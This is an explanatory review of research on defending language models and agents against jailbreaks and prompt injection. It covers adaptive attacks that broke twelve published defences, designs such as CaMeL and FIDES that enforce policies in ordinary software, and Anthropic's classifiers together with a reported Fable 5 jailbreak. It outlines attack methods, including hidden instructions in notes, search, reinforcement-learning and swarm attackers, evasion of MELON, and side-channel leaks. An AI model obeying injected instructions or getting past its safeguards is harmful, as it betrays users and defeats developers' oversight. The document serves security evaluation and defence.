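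Requiring the filter to be weaker than the model is realistic, because a filter that costs as much as the model would often be too expensive. Ball and colleagues also argue that a filter as capable as the model would itself need to be made safe, and that a developer with a safe one could use it instead of the model.

The paper acknowledges that the model in its main theorem is contrived, since the model looks for locked messages in its prompts and obeys them. But it argues that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until somebody exploited them, and cites the theft of more than 60 million dollars from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. The theorem shows only that no filtering method works for every possible model. It doesn't show that filters must fail for an honestly trained model, so the paper's conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety goes further than its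 proofs.

The theorem on filtering a model's replies is stronger in one respect, because it holds even for filters that run longer than the model. It relies on a special definition of harm, which counts a reply as harmful if it contains a certain kind of locked message. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which restates the theorem in a more general framework, notes that this definition depends on the reply alone, while the filter sees both the prompt and the reply. Ball and colleagues agree that a filter for replies is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They are more concerned with replies whose harm is hard to judge, such as a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain clients.

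## Twelve language-model defences retested in 2025

The theorems about filters involve models built to defeat them, but real defences have also failed on language models that nobody built for that purpose. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two of its leaders, Carlini and Tramèr, had earlier broken many image-classifier defences in much the same way.

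### Four kinds of defence

Prompting defences change the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a passage tuned by an optimiser to prevent jailbreaks.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model further on examples of attacks, which is meant to teach it to resist new attacks as well.

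Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. The first three are small classifiers trained on both harmless prompts and known attacks.

The last two defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it. MELON runs an AI agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the material it was reading, not from the user.

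### Four kinds of attacker

All the attackers work in a loop. They propose text, score its effect on the defended model, keep the best attempts and use them to write the next ones.

- **Gradient attacks** use the model's weights to choose which tokens to replace.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a second language model to write attacks, adjusting its weights towards whatever scored well.
- **Search** also uses a language model to write attacks, but leaves its weights alone. It shows the model promising earlier attempts and asks for better ones, with up to 800 queries to the target for each scenario.
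- **Human attackers** work by trial and error. More than 500 people entered an online competition with 20,000 dollars in prizes.

### What the new attacks did

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks with simulated tools while an attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads. The table gives the results for seven of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The standard attack is a fixed template that comes with AgentDojo.

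| Defence | Success of the standard attack | Success of the search attack | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

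The eighth defence, MetaSecAlign, is itself a language model. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent, but the search attack reached 96 per cent. On other benchmarks, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers. It also defeated StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case the researchers tried.

Nasr and colleagues report that the attack success rate against Spotlighting rose from about 1 per cent to over 95 per cent. The 1 per cent figure comes from using Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model on which the standard attack succeeded 5 per cent of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made almost no difference even to the standard attack's success rate. Most of the apparent robustness therefore came from the underlying model.

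### Why lists of old attacks mislead

A fixed list contains attacks that worked on earlier models, and developers have often trained newer models and filters on those attacks or similar ones. GPT-5 Mini, for example, resisted the standard attack every time, with or without a defence, but the search attack succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios without a defence and in 47 to 81 per cent with one.

Later studies found the same problem. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that template attacks almost never worked on MetaSecAlign, but attacks written by a trained attacker got through. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, uses an attacker that can change its approach over several rounds. Its success rate is at most 1 per cent if only its first attempt counts.

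Testing with a fixed list of prompts can also fail to show which of two defences is weaker. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) compared Spotlighting with a "self-reminder", a note in the prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompts succeeded 7 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and 8 per cent against the self-reminder. When the attacker had ten attempts, the rates rose to 31 per cent against Spotlighting and 16 per cent against the self-reminder.

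An adaptive attacker gets more attempts than a fixed list allows, and can also learn from the replies. Bayoumi and colleagues measured these two advantages separately, using 100 harmful requests to an undefended model, Qwen2.5-7B. Fixed prompts succeeded on 33 of them. An attacker with ten attempts succeeded on 70 when it was told only that each attempt had failed, and on 72 when it could read the replies. Most of the gain therefore came from trying again with new wording. But the attacker was a small model, and a more capable one might learn more from the replies.

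Knowing how the defence works can also help an attacker. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time without this knowledge and 95 per cent with it. The informed attacker wrote instructions that applied only when the agent was not summarising, so MELON's second run did not reveal the attack.

### Why text is harder to test than images

No automated attack on language models is as reliable as projected gradient descent is on image classifiers. Projected gradient descent changes pixels slightly in the direction the gradient indicates. An attacker working on text has to replace whole tokens, and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of such a large change. GCG, the best-known gradient attack on text, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to tune 20 tokens.

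*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested whether GCG's use of the gradient helps at all. On a small model, Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, and a version that picked replacement tokens at random succeeded about 33 per cent. In the main comparison, a search in which a language model wrote readable attacks succeeded 45 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for GCG. GCG's attacks worked less than 2 per cent of the time when the researchers tried them on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

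Text also has no equivalent of the small neighbourhood around an image. That neighbourhood gives testers a definite region to search and trainers a definite set of changes to train against. Someone who hides instructions in an email can write anything and phrase the same instruction in countless ways, so a tester can't tell how much of the range of possible texts an attack has covered.

Success is also harder to measure. A wrong label is easy to recognise, but testers often use another model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and an attacker can learn to fool that model. During the tests of StruQ, the attacking model got a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which was not evidence that the defence had failed. The researchers checked all the attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

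Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". As with images, this applies to any evaluation based on attacks, including their own, so PIGuard may be weaker than its 71 per cent attack success rate suggests. Existing proofs of robustness for text, such as the one for erase-and-check, cover only narrow kinds of change to the input.

### People against programs

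Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attack on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search.

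Automated attackers have improved since then. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model that learned to write attacks by competing against models that were learning to resist them. On scenarios from a 2025 competition, GPT-Red found many more successful attacks than the human competitors had (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). The researchers caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that it would miss.

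By autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models resisted more than 99 per cent of the attacks that people had written for that competition's organiser, Gray Swan. But these were old attacks replayed against new models, so this was another test against a fixed list. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger attacker, built from 16 AI agents that shared notes and copied each other's best attempts. With up to 320 queries per scenario, it got past Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, in 34 of 100 scenarios, and past each of three leading open-weight models in 99.

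### How much computation to allow an attacker

Nasr and colleagues give the attacker plenty of computation. Like the critics of obfuscated gradients in 2018, they don't count a defence as robust merely because it is slow to break. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day.

This choice hardly affects their main results. When the search succeeded against the defences in the table, it typically needed only 14 to 46 queries, which almost anyone could run.

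The success of attacks on stronger models depends heavily on the attacker's resources. When Kurakin and colleagues used weaker Gemini models as attackers, none got past Gemini 4 Argon in 150 queries. With Argon itself as the attacker, attacks succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within 320. The model's true robustness on these scenarios is therefore at most 66 per cent, but its developer also needs to know how much effort an attack takes. A company can block an account that sends hundreds of suspicious messages. Blocking accounts is less useful against prompt injection, because the attacker can practise on their own account and send the victim only the version that works.

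A useful report would give the attack success rate at several budgets and name the attacking model. Developers may also need to search much harder for attacks than academic teams can. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours looking for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, or about 29,000 GPUs running for a day.

### The value of a partial defence

Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks and are useful as one layer among several. But the table shows that some filters also interfere with normal use. PIGuard lowered the search attack's success rate from 100 to 71 per cent, but nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

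Bayoumi and colleagues got a better trade-off by combining a prompting defence with a second step in which the model reviews its own reply. Over ten attempts, this lowered attack success from 74 to 45 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B and from 48 to 12 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of safe requests written to look harmful, wrong refusals rose from 10 to 20 per cent on Qwen and from 8 to 26 per cent on Llama.

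The value of such a reduction depends on how much harm a successful attack does. A company that loses a little money with each successful attack benefits from every one it prevents. If a single success would be disastrous, a partial defence mainly delays it. If each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of success, an attacker has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The delay is useful if someone is watching for repeated attempts and can respond.

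### Why success rates are hard to compare

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the twelve defences by their results, because they tested different defences on different benchmarks. The underlying model also affects the results, as the Spotlighting figures show.

Researchers also count successes differently. Hofer and colleagues report that their best attack on GPT-5 succeeded in 4.7 per cent of tests, but succeeded at least once in 30 per cent of scenarios over four runs. In the human competition, 9 per cent of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence and 24 per cent succeeded with PromptGuard. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to help attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part in each challenge and how many poor attempts they submitted.

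The judge can also create a false difference between models. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, first scored replies with a program that searched for standard refusal phrases. By this measure, attacks succeeded 17 per cent of the time on Llama-3-8B and 41 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. When a language model judged the same replies, the rates were 17 and 18 per cent. The results differed partly because the program missed refusals written with curly apostrophes.

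Even results for a single model can differ widely. The swarm of agents beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in 99 of 100 scenarios in the main test by Kurakin and colleagues, but a version of the swarm succeeded in only 6 of 80 on AgentDojo. In the AgentDojo test, the attacking model was weaker and had 25 queries instead of 320, and Google's extra defences were switched on. The attacker's goals in AgentDojo are also openly malicious, while most of those in the main test were harmless actions that the user hadn't requested, so a model couldn't resist just by recognising harm.

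### Defences tested against adaptive attackers in 2026

Researchers have tested some newer defences against adaptive attacks from the start. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacker against each version of the model it evaluates. Other defences still fail such tests. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found this in *PISmith* when they trained an attacker and tried it on leading prompt-injection defences across 13 benchmarks.

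In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added attacks from a trained attacker to a defender's training data. The attacker kept reusing two templates, and the success rate of one kind of attack the defender had not seen rose from 26 to 31 per cent. The researchers then rewarded the attacker for variety and trained the defender to check before each action whether the action follows from the user's request.

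Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time against the resulting defence, RETA, and their average success rate was 2.9 per cent on one of the two models tested. Each attack was run on only 40 cases, so that average corresponds to 7 successes in 240 attempts. If those successes were all in different cases, an attacker who tried all six methods would succeed in 7 of the 40, or 17.5 per cent.

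OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in the competition scenarios, it succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time, and none of the old human attacks worked. On other attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, some of them chosen for their strength, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of the time. OpenAI used GPT-Red for both training and testing, so a different attacker might do better, as new adversaries did against KataGo. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

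Another option is to put the defence outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that launched more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that depended on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held used ordinary program code to check each reply before the user saw it, and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar designs, which use ordinary software to control what an agent does, because the attacks were certain to fail in most of the scenarios the researchers had chosen.

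## Protecting an AI agent with ordinary software: CaMeL

CaMeL is designed to protect an AI agent from prompt injection even if every attack manipulates the agent's language models. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL uses ordinary software to limit what a manipulated model can do, whereas most defences try to stop hidden instructions from manipulating the model in the first place.

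### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a design proposed in 2023 by the programmer Simon Willison that splits an agent into two language models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, such as functions that read files or send email. Untrusted text goes only to a quarantined model, which has no tools.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledges a flaw in his design. If the quarantined model has to find an email address in a document, instructions hidden there can make it return the attacker's address, and the agent will then send its email to the attacker. CaMeL therefore adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every action.

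### Following one request

Suppose a user writes "Send report.pdf to the address in this note", and the note comes from outside the company. The privileged model sees only this request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

```
note = read_file("note.txt")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the email address", note)
report = read_file("report.pdf")
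send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

The interpreter runs the program line by line and attaches tags to every value. The tags record where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). The address inherits the note's tags because the quarantined model extracted it from the note. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that examines the tool, its inputs and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

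Suppose the note contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox to a stranger. The program has no step that opens the mailbox, and the quarantined model has no tool that could open it, so the hidden text can only change the address the report is sent to. If the policy allows the report to be sent only to people who may read it, the interpreter will block an email to the stranger or ask the user to approve it.

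The policy doesn't check whether the address is the one the user meant. If Bob and Carol are both allowed to read the report, hidden text can redirect Bob's copy to Carol. If the note gives a new client's real address, the interpreter will also stop that email until the user approves it.

### What the design guarantees

The agent takes only actions that the program already contains and the policy allows, whatever the untrusted text contains. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first restriction control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can influence which of the program's branches runs, but it cannot add a new one.

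The argument doesn't depend on how the quarantined model responds to a note, so nobody has to test the agent on 10^100 possible notes. It also holds even if an attacker writes the entire note, whereas most certificates for classifiers cover only small changes to the input.

The guarantee depends on the user's request, the policy, the tags and the interpreter. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that an attacker may trick a user into entering a harmful prompt, which the privileged model will treat as trusted. They also expect policies to become inconsistent in companies with hundreds of tools. If a policy wrongly allows an action, the interpreter will let it through.

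The interpreter may have errors too. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that an untrusted value could become trusted when a CaMeL program inserted it into a longer piece of text. Another error occurs when a program skips a step because of a secret. Suppose a program sets "rich" to "yes" and then changes it to "no" if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never tags "rich" as depending on a secret. If a later step emails an outsider only when "rich" is "yes", the interpreter allows the email, which reveals that the balance is high. Hidden text cannot add these steps to the program, so the leak occurs only if the privileged model writes them itself.

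Information can also leak through side channels, which are observable effects that the tags don't cover. In an example from Tallam and Miller, a program fetches a web page a secret number of times, and the owner of the page counts the visits. Garby and colleagues found a similar leak in how CaMeL retries failed programs. Each retry can reveal one bit of information, whether the policy blocked the last attempt, and many retries can together reveal the whole secret.

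Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents that rules out such tracking errors. They proved that secret data cannot affect what an outsider observes, except through whether a program finishes. The proof checker Lean verified the proof, which covers the interpreter that calls the language model.

### Results on AgentDojo

An interpreter that blocked every action would be perfectly secure but useless. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore notes that evaluators have to measure task completion separately. The table shows results for CaMeL on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used. The GPT-4o figures are from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), which took the CaMeL results from CaMeL's developers. The second test is from *SecureClaw* (2026), and the banking test is from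 Garby and colleagues.

| Test | Protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, GPT-4o | None | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| All tasks, GPT-4o | CaMeL | 53.6% | 0% |
| All tasks, *SecureClaw* rerun | CaMeL | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| Banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |

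*SecureClaw* presents a competing defence, and its test required adapting CaMeL's code, which may partly explain the low figure. But the banking test also shows a large loss of usefulness, most of which seems to come from the policies. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a bill and pay it, so untrusted data has to reach the payment tool.

Tasks also fail because the privileged model has to write the program before it sees any data. It can't plan for "do everything on my to-do list" without reading the list. This restriction affects stronger models less. With policies off, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered completion of industrial maintenance tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL also needs more computation. Debenedetti and colleagues report that it uses a median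 of about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent.

One banking task shows why control-flow integrity isn't enough without policies. The user asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. With policies off, the privileged model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. Control-flow integrity held because every action was already in the program, but whoever wrote the file controlled the agent.

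The absence of successful attacks on AgentDojo is weak evidence in itself. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a simple filter, a language model that deletes suspicious text from the tools' output. The filter also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 74.1 per cent of its tasks, far more than with CaMeL. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. In a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no protection. Although the filter scored higher than CaMeL, it relies on a model's judgement, as did many of the defences that adaptive attacks broke in 2025. CaMeL's design prevents an attack from adding a step to its program, however cleverly the attack is worded.

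### Later designs

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses similar tags but plans one step at a time. It hides untrusted data from the planning model, which can call a quarantined model to extract a limited answer, such as a yes or no on whether an email contains a meeting request, that leaves little room for hidden instructions. With GPT-4o and policies on, FIDES completed between 41 and 59 per cent of tasks in each of AgentDojo's four settings, compared with 70 to 99 per cent for an ordinary agent without policies. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks on FIDES, but the researchers examined them and judged that none had really succeeded.

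In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles bug reports. A hidden instruction in a report may cause the agent to open a file of passwords, but FIDES then blocks it from posting a public comment because the file is tagged "private". However, FIDES treats a tool's data as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label the tool.

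CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks CaMeL's programs before they run. A company might require that an agent never disconnect a computer from the network without approval. A tool called a model checker examines every path through the program and reports any that break the rule, so the privileged model can revise the program before the agent acts. Like the faster verifiers for neural networks, it sometimes rejects a safe program because the check includes paths that could never occur.

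Protecting each agent separately does not protect a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues had one CaMeL agent fetch job applicants' details from a database and another send a summary to a colleague. Hidden text in the database contained an instruction to send the details to an outside address. The coordinating agent included the summary in its instructions to the second agent, whose privileged model treated the hidden text as a trusted request and emailed the outside address. The researchers solved this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. None of the AgentDojo attacks then succeeded against any of the five models, even though policies were off throughout.

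Agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen are harder to protect. A policy for sending email can refer to the recipient, but a click at certain coordinates might log the user in, delete data or open a malicious website. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts CaMeL to these agents without using policies. The program includes steps for common obstacles, such as cookie notices, so an attacker can disguise an advertisement as one, and the agent will click on it and open the attacker's website. The adapted system also completed fewer tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it kept 57 per cent of the unprotected agent's successes when it had five attempts at each task, and 28 per cent when it had one.

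Most of these systems can ask a person to approve an action that the policy would block. Willison warns that people who see too many such requests start approving everything, and Microsoft's *Information-flow control* makes the same point. A tired user's approval can undo the protection. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) recommends a fixed limit on the number of requests, with human review only for questions that a policy cannot settle.

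### Harm that a policy cannot describe

Policies work well against prompt injection because the people who write them can list the actions to prevent, such as sending a private file to someone who isn't allowed to read it. The interpreter can detect such an action from the tool, its inputs and their tags, without analysing the meaning of any text.

A policy cannot detect false content in an action that it allows. Garby and colleagues built an agent in their new programming language, which lets programs declare chosen data trusted. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the bill. A stricter policy would have blocked these payments, but it would also have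 blocked payments of genuine bills.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* reports a similar result. With its policies on, 2 of 156 attacks succeeded against one small model and 12 of 156 against another. Every successful attack falsified the content of a report that the agent was allowed to write. The threat model of *Kairos* (2026), another system that checks an agent's actions, excludes harm caused by the agent's reply alone.

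In a jailbreak, the harm usually comes from that reply. The attacker is also the user, so the request that CaMeL trusts is the attack. Instructions for making a poison and a recipe for soup can both be plain text that goes from the same model to the same person, with identical tags. Blocking only the poison instructions requires judging what the text means. Developers usually leave that judgment to the model itself or to a safety classifier, and attackers can try to fool either.

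Ordinary software can still limit what a jailbroken agent does with its tools. For agents that control industrial equipment, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* recommends fixed numerical limits on the settings they may choose. Those limits apply even when a harmful instruction comes from the user.

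## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested before release and broken

To stop jailbreaks, AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and add safety classifiers as a second layer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol relied on both layers. The companies released both models in the summer of 2026 after long testing.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early system of this kind. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about which content the model may produce. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then writes many example prompts and replies, both allowed and forbidden. Anthropic translates some of these into other languages and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks.

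The examples train two classifiers, one for the user's messages and one for the model's answers. The training data also includes harmless questions, so that the classifiers block fewer of them by mistake. If a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can revise the rules and generate fresh examples.

### A bug bounty that found nothing and a public challenge that did

Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak for a prototype, here meaning a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

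The prototype also refused too many harmless questions and needed a lot of computation. Anthropic improved it and tested the new version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that worked from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Refusals of harmless questions rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and computation rose by 23.7 per cent.

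In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. For five days nobody got answers to all eight. On the last two days four participants did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. (Anthropic's later page on the next version credits the bug bounty with this jailbreak, but the 2025 page places it in the public challenge.)

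The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 339 people who got past at least one question in the challenge spent about 3,700 hours on it. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random, on average once every 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour bounty would still have a 44 per cent chance of finding none.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have updated them in normal use. On the other hand, one attacker needs far less than 3,700 hours. That total was spread across a large group, who spent about 11 hours each within a week.

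### A cheaper successor

The first classifiers examined questions and answers separately, so they could miss harmful answers that looked harmless on their own. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a single classifier that reads both together cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but increased computation by 50 per cent.

Anthropic therefore put a probe in front of it, which takes much less computation. The probe is a simple formula applied to the activations that the model already computes as it writes. It screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. If the full check adds 50 per cent to the computation for an exchange, and the probe sends on one exchange in fifty, the average computation rises by only 1 per cent.

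A false alarm from the probe uses a little computation but doesn't bother the user, so Anthropic can make the probe very sensitive. It has to be sensitive, because the stronger classifier checks only what the probe flags.

The finished system increases computation by about 1 per cent. In a month of real use it refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

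Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. With certain methods, its score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from 74 per cent to as low as 32 per cent. This makes those jailbreaks less useful to an attacker, but the loss varied between methods, and Anthropic expects attackers to find new ones that preserve more of the model's ability.

### Claude Fable 5 before its release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards had to keep that ability from the general public.

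In a later post, Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four categories:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers are meant to block all of these.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Security professionals do this legitimately, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to verify who is asking.
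- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests and block a large share.
- **Benign use**, such as ordinary debugging. The classifiers are meant to allow this.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. It made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model. Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest will stop 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

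Before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak. At launch, Anthropic had said it expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, and probably a universal one eventually.

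### Three days later

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

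The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

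### Whether the bypass mattered

The directive cited national security, but Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the concern. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote to the company that weeks of negotiation had brought "significant progress". According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, he added that Anthropic was committed to working with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments.

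The government's concern is defensible. Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's capabilities, and only the safeguards keep the public from using them. When someone finds a gap in those safeguards, an outsider can't immediately tell how large it is. This gap remained after thousands of hours of testing before release.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, and that the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known. When it tested other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, and every model, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. But it argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading company could release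 a new one.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the Amazon researchers had not extracted anything dangerous. It is weaker evidence about what their technique could have extracted, because a flaw that every model can find doesn't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. A better test would use flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

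The 99 per cent figure applies only to the technique in the report. KataGo similarly learned to beat the ring attacks it had trained against, but then lost to retrained versions of those attacks.

The Amazon report also did not refute Anthropic's pre-release claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, since the jailbreak it described was narrow. The two sides disagreed about which kinds of failure should count, and they had not settled that beforehand.

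### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the episode Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The early version that Anthropic published rates a jailbreak of a model's cyber safeguards from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available, including weaker AI models.
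- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for. A method that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known method into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the method. A public one gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero.

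The assessor adds up the four scores to get a level, then may raise it but not lower it. The assessor may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 whatever the other three scores are.

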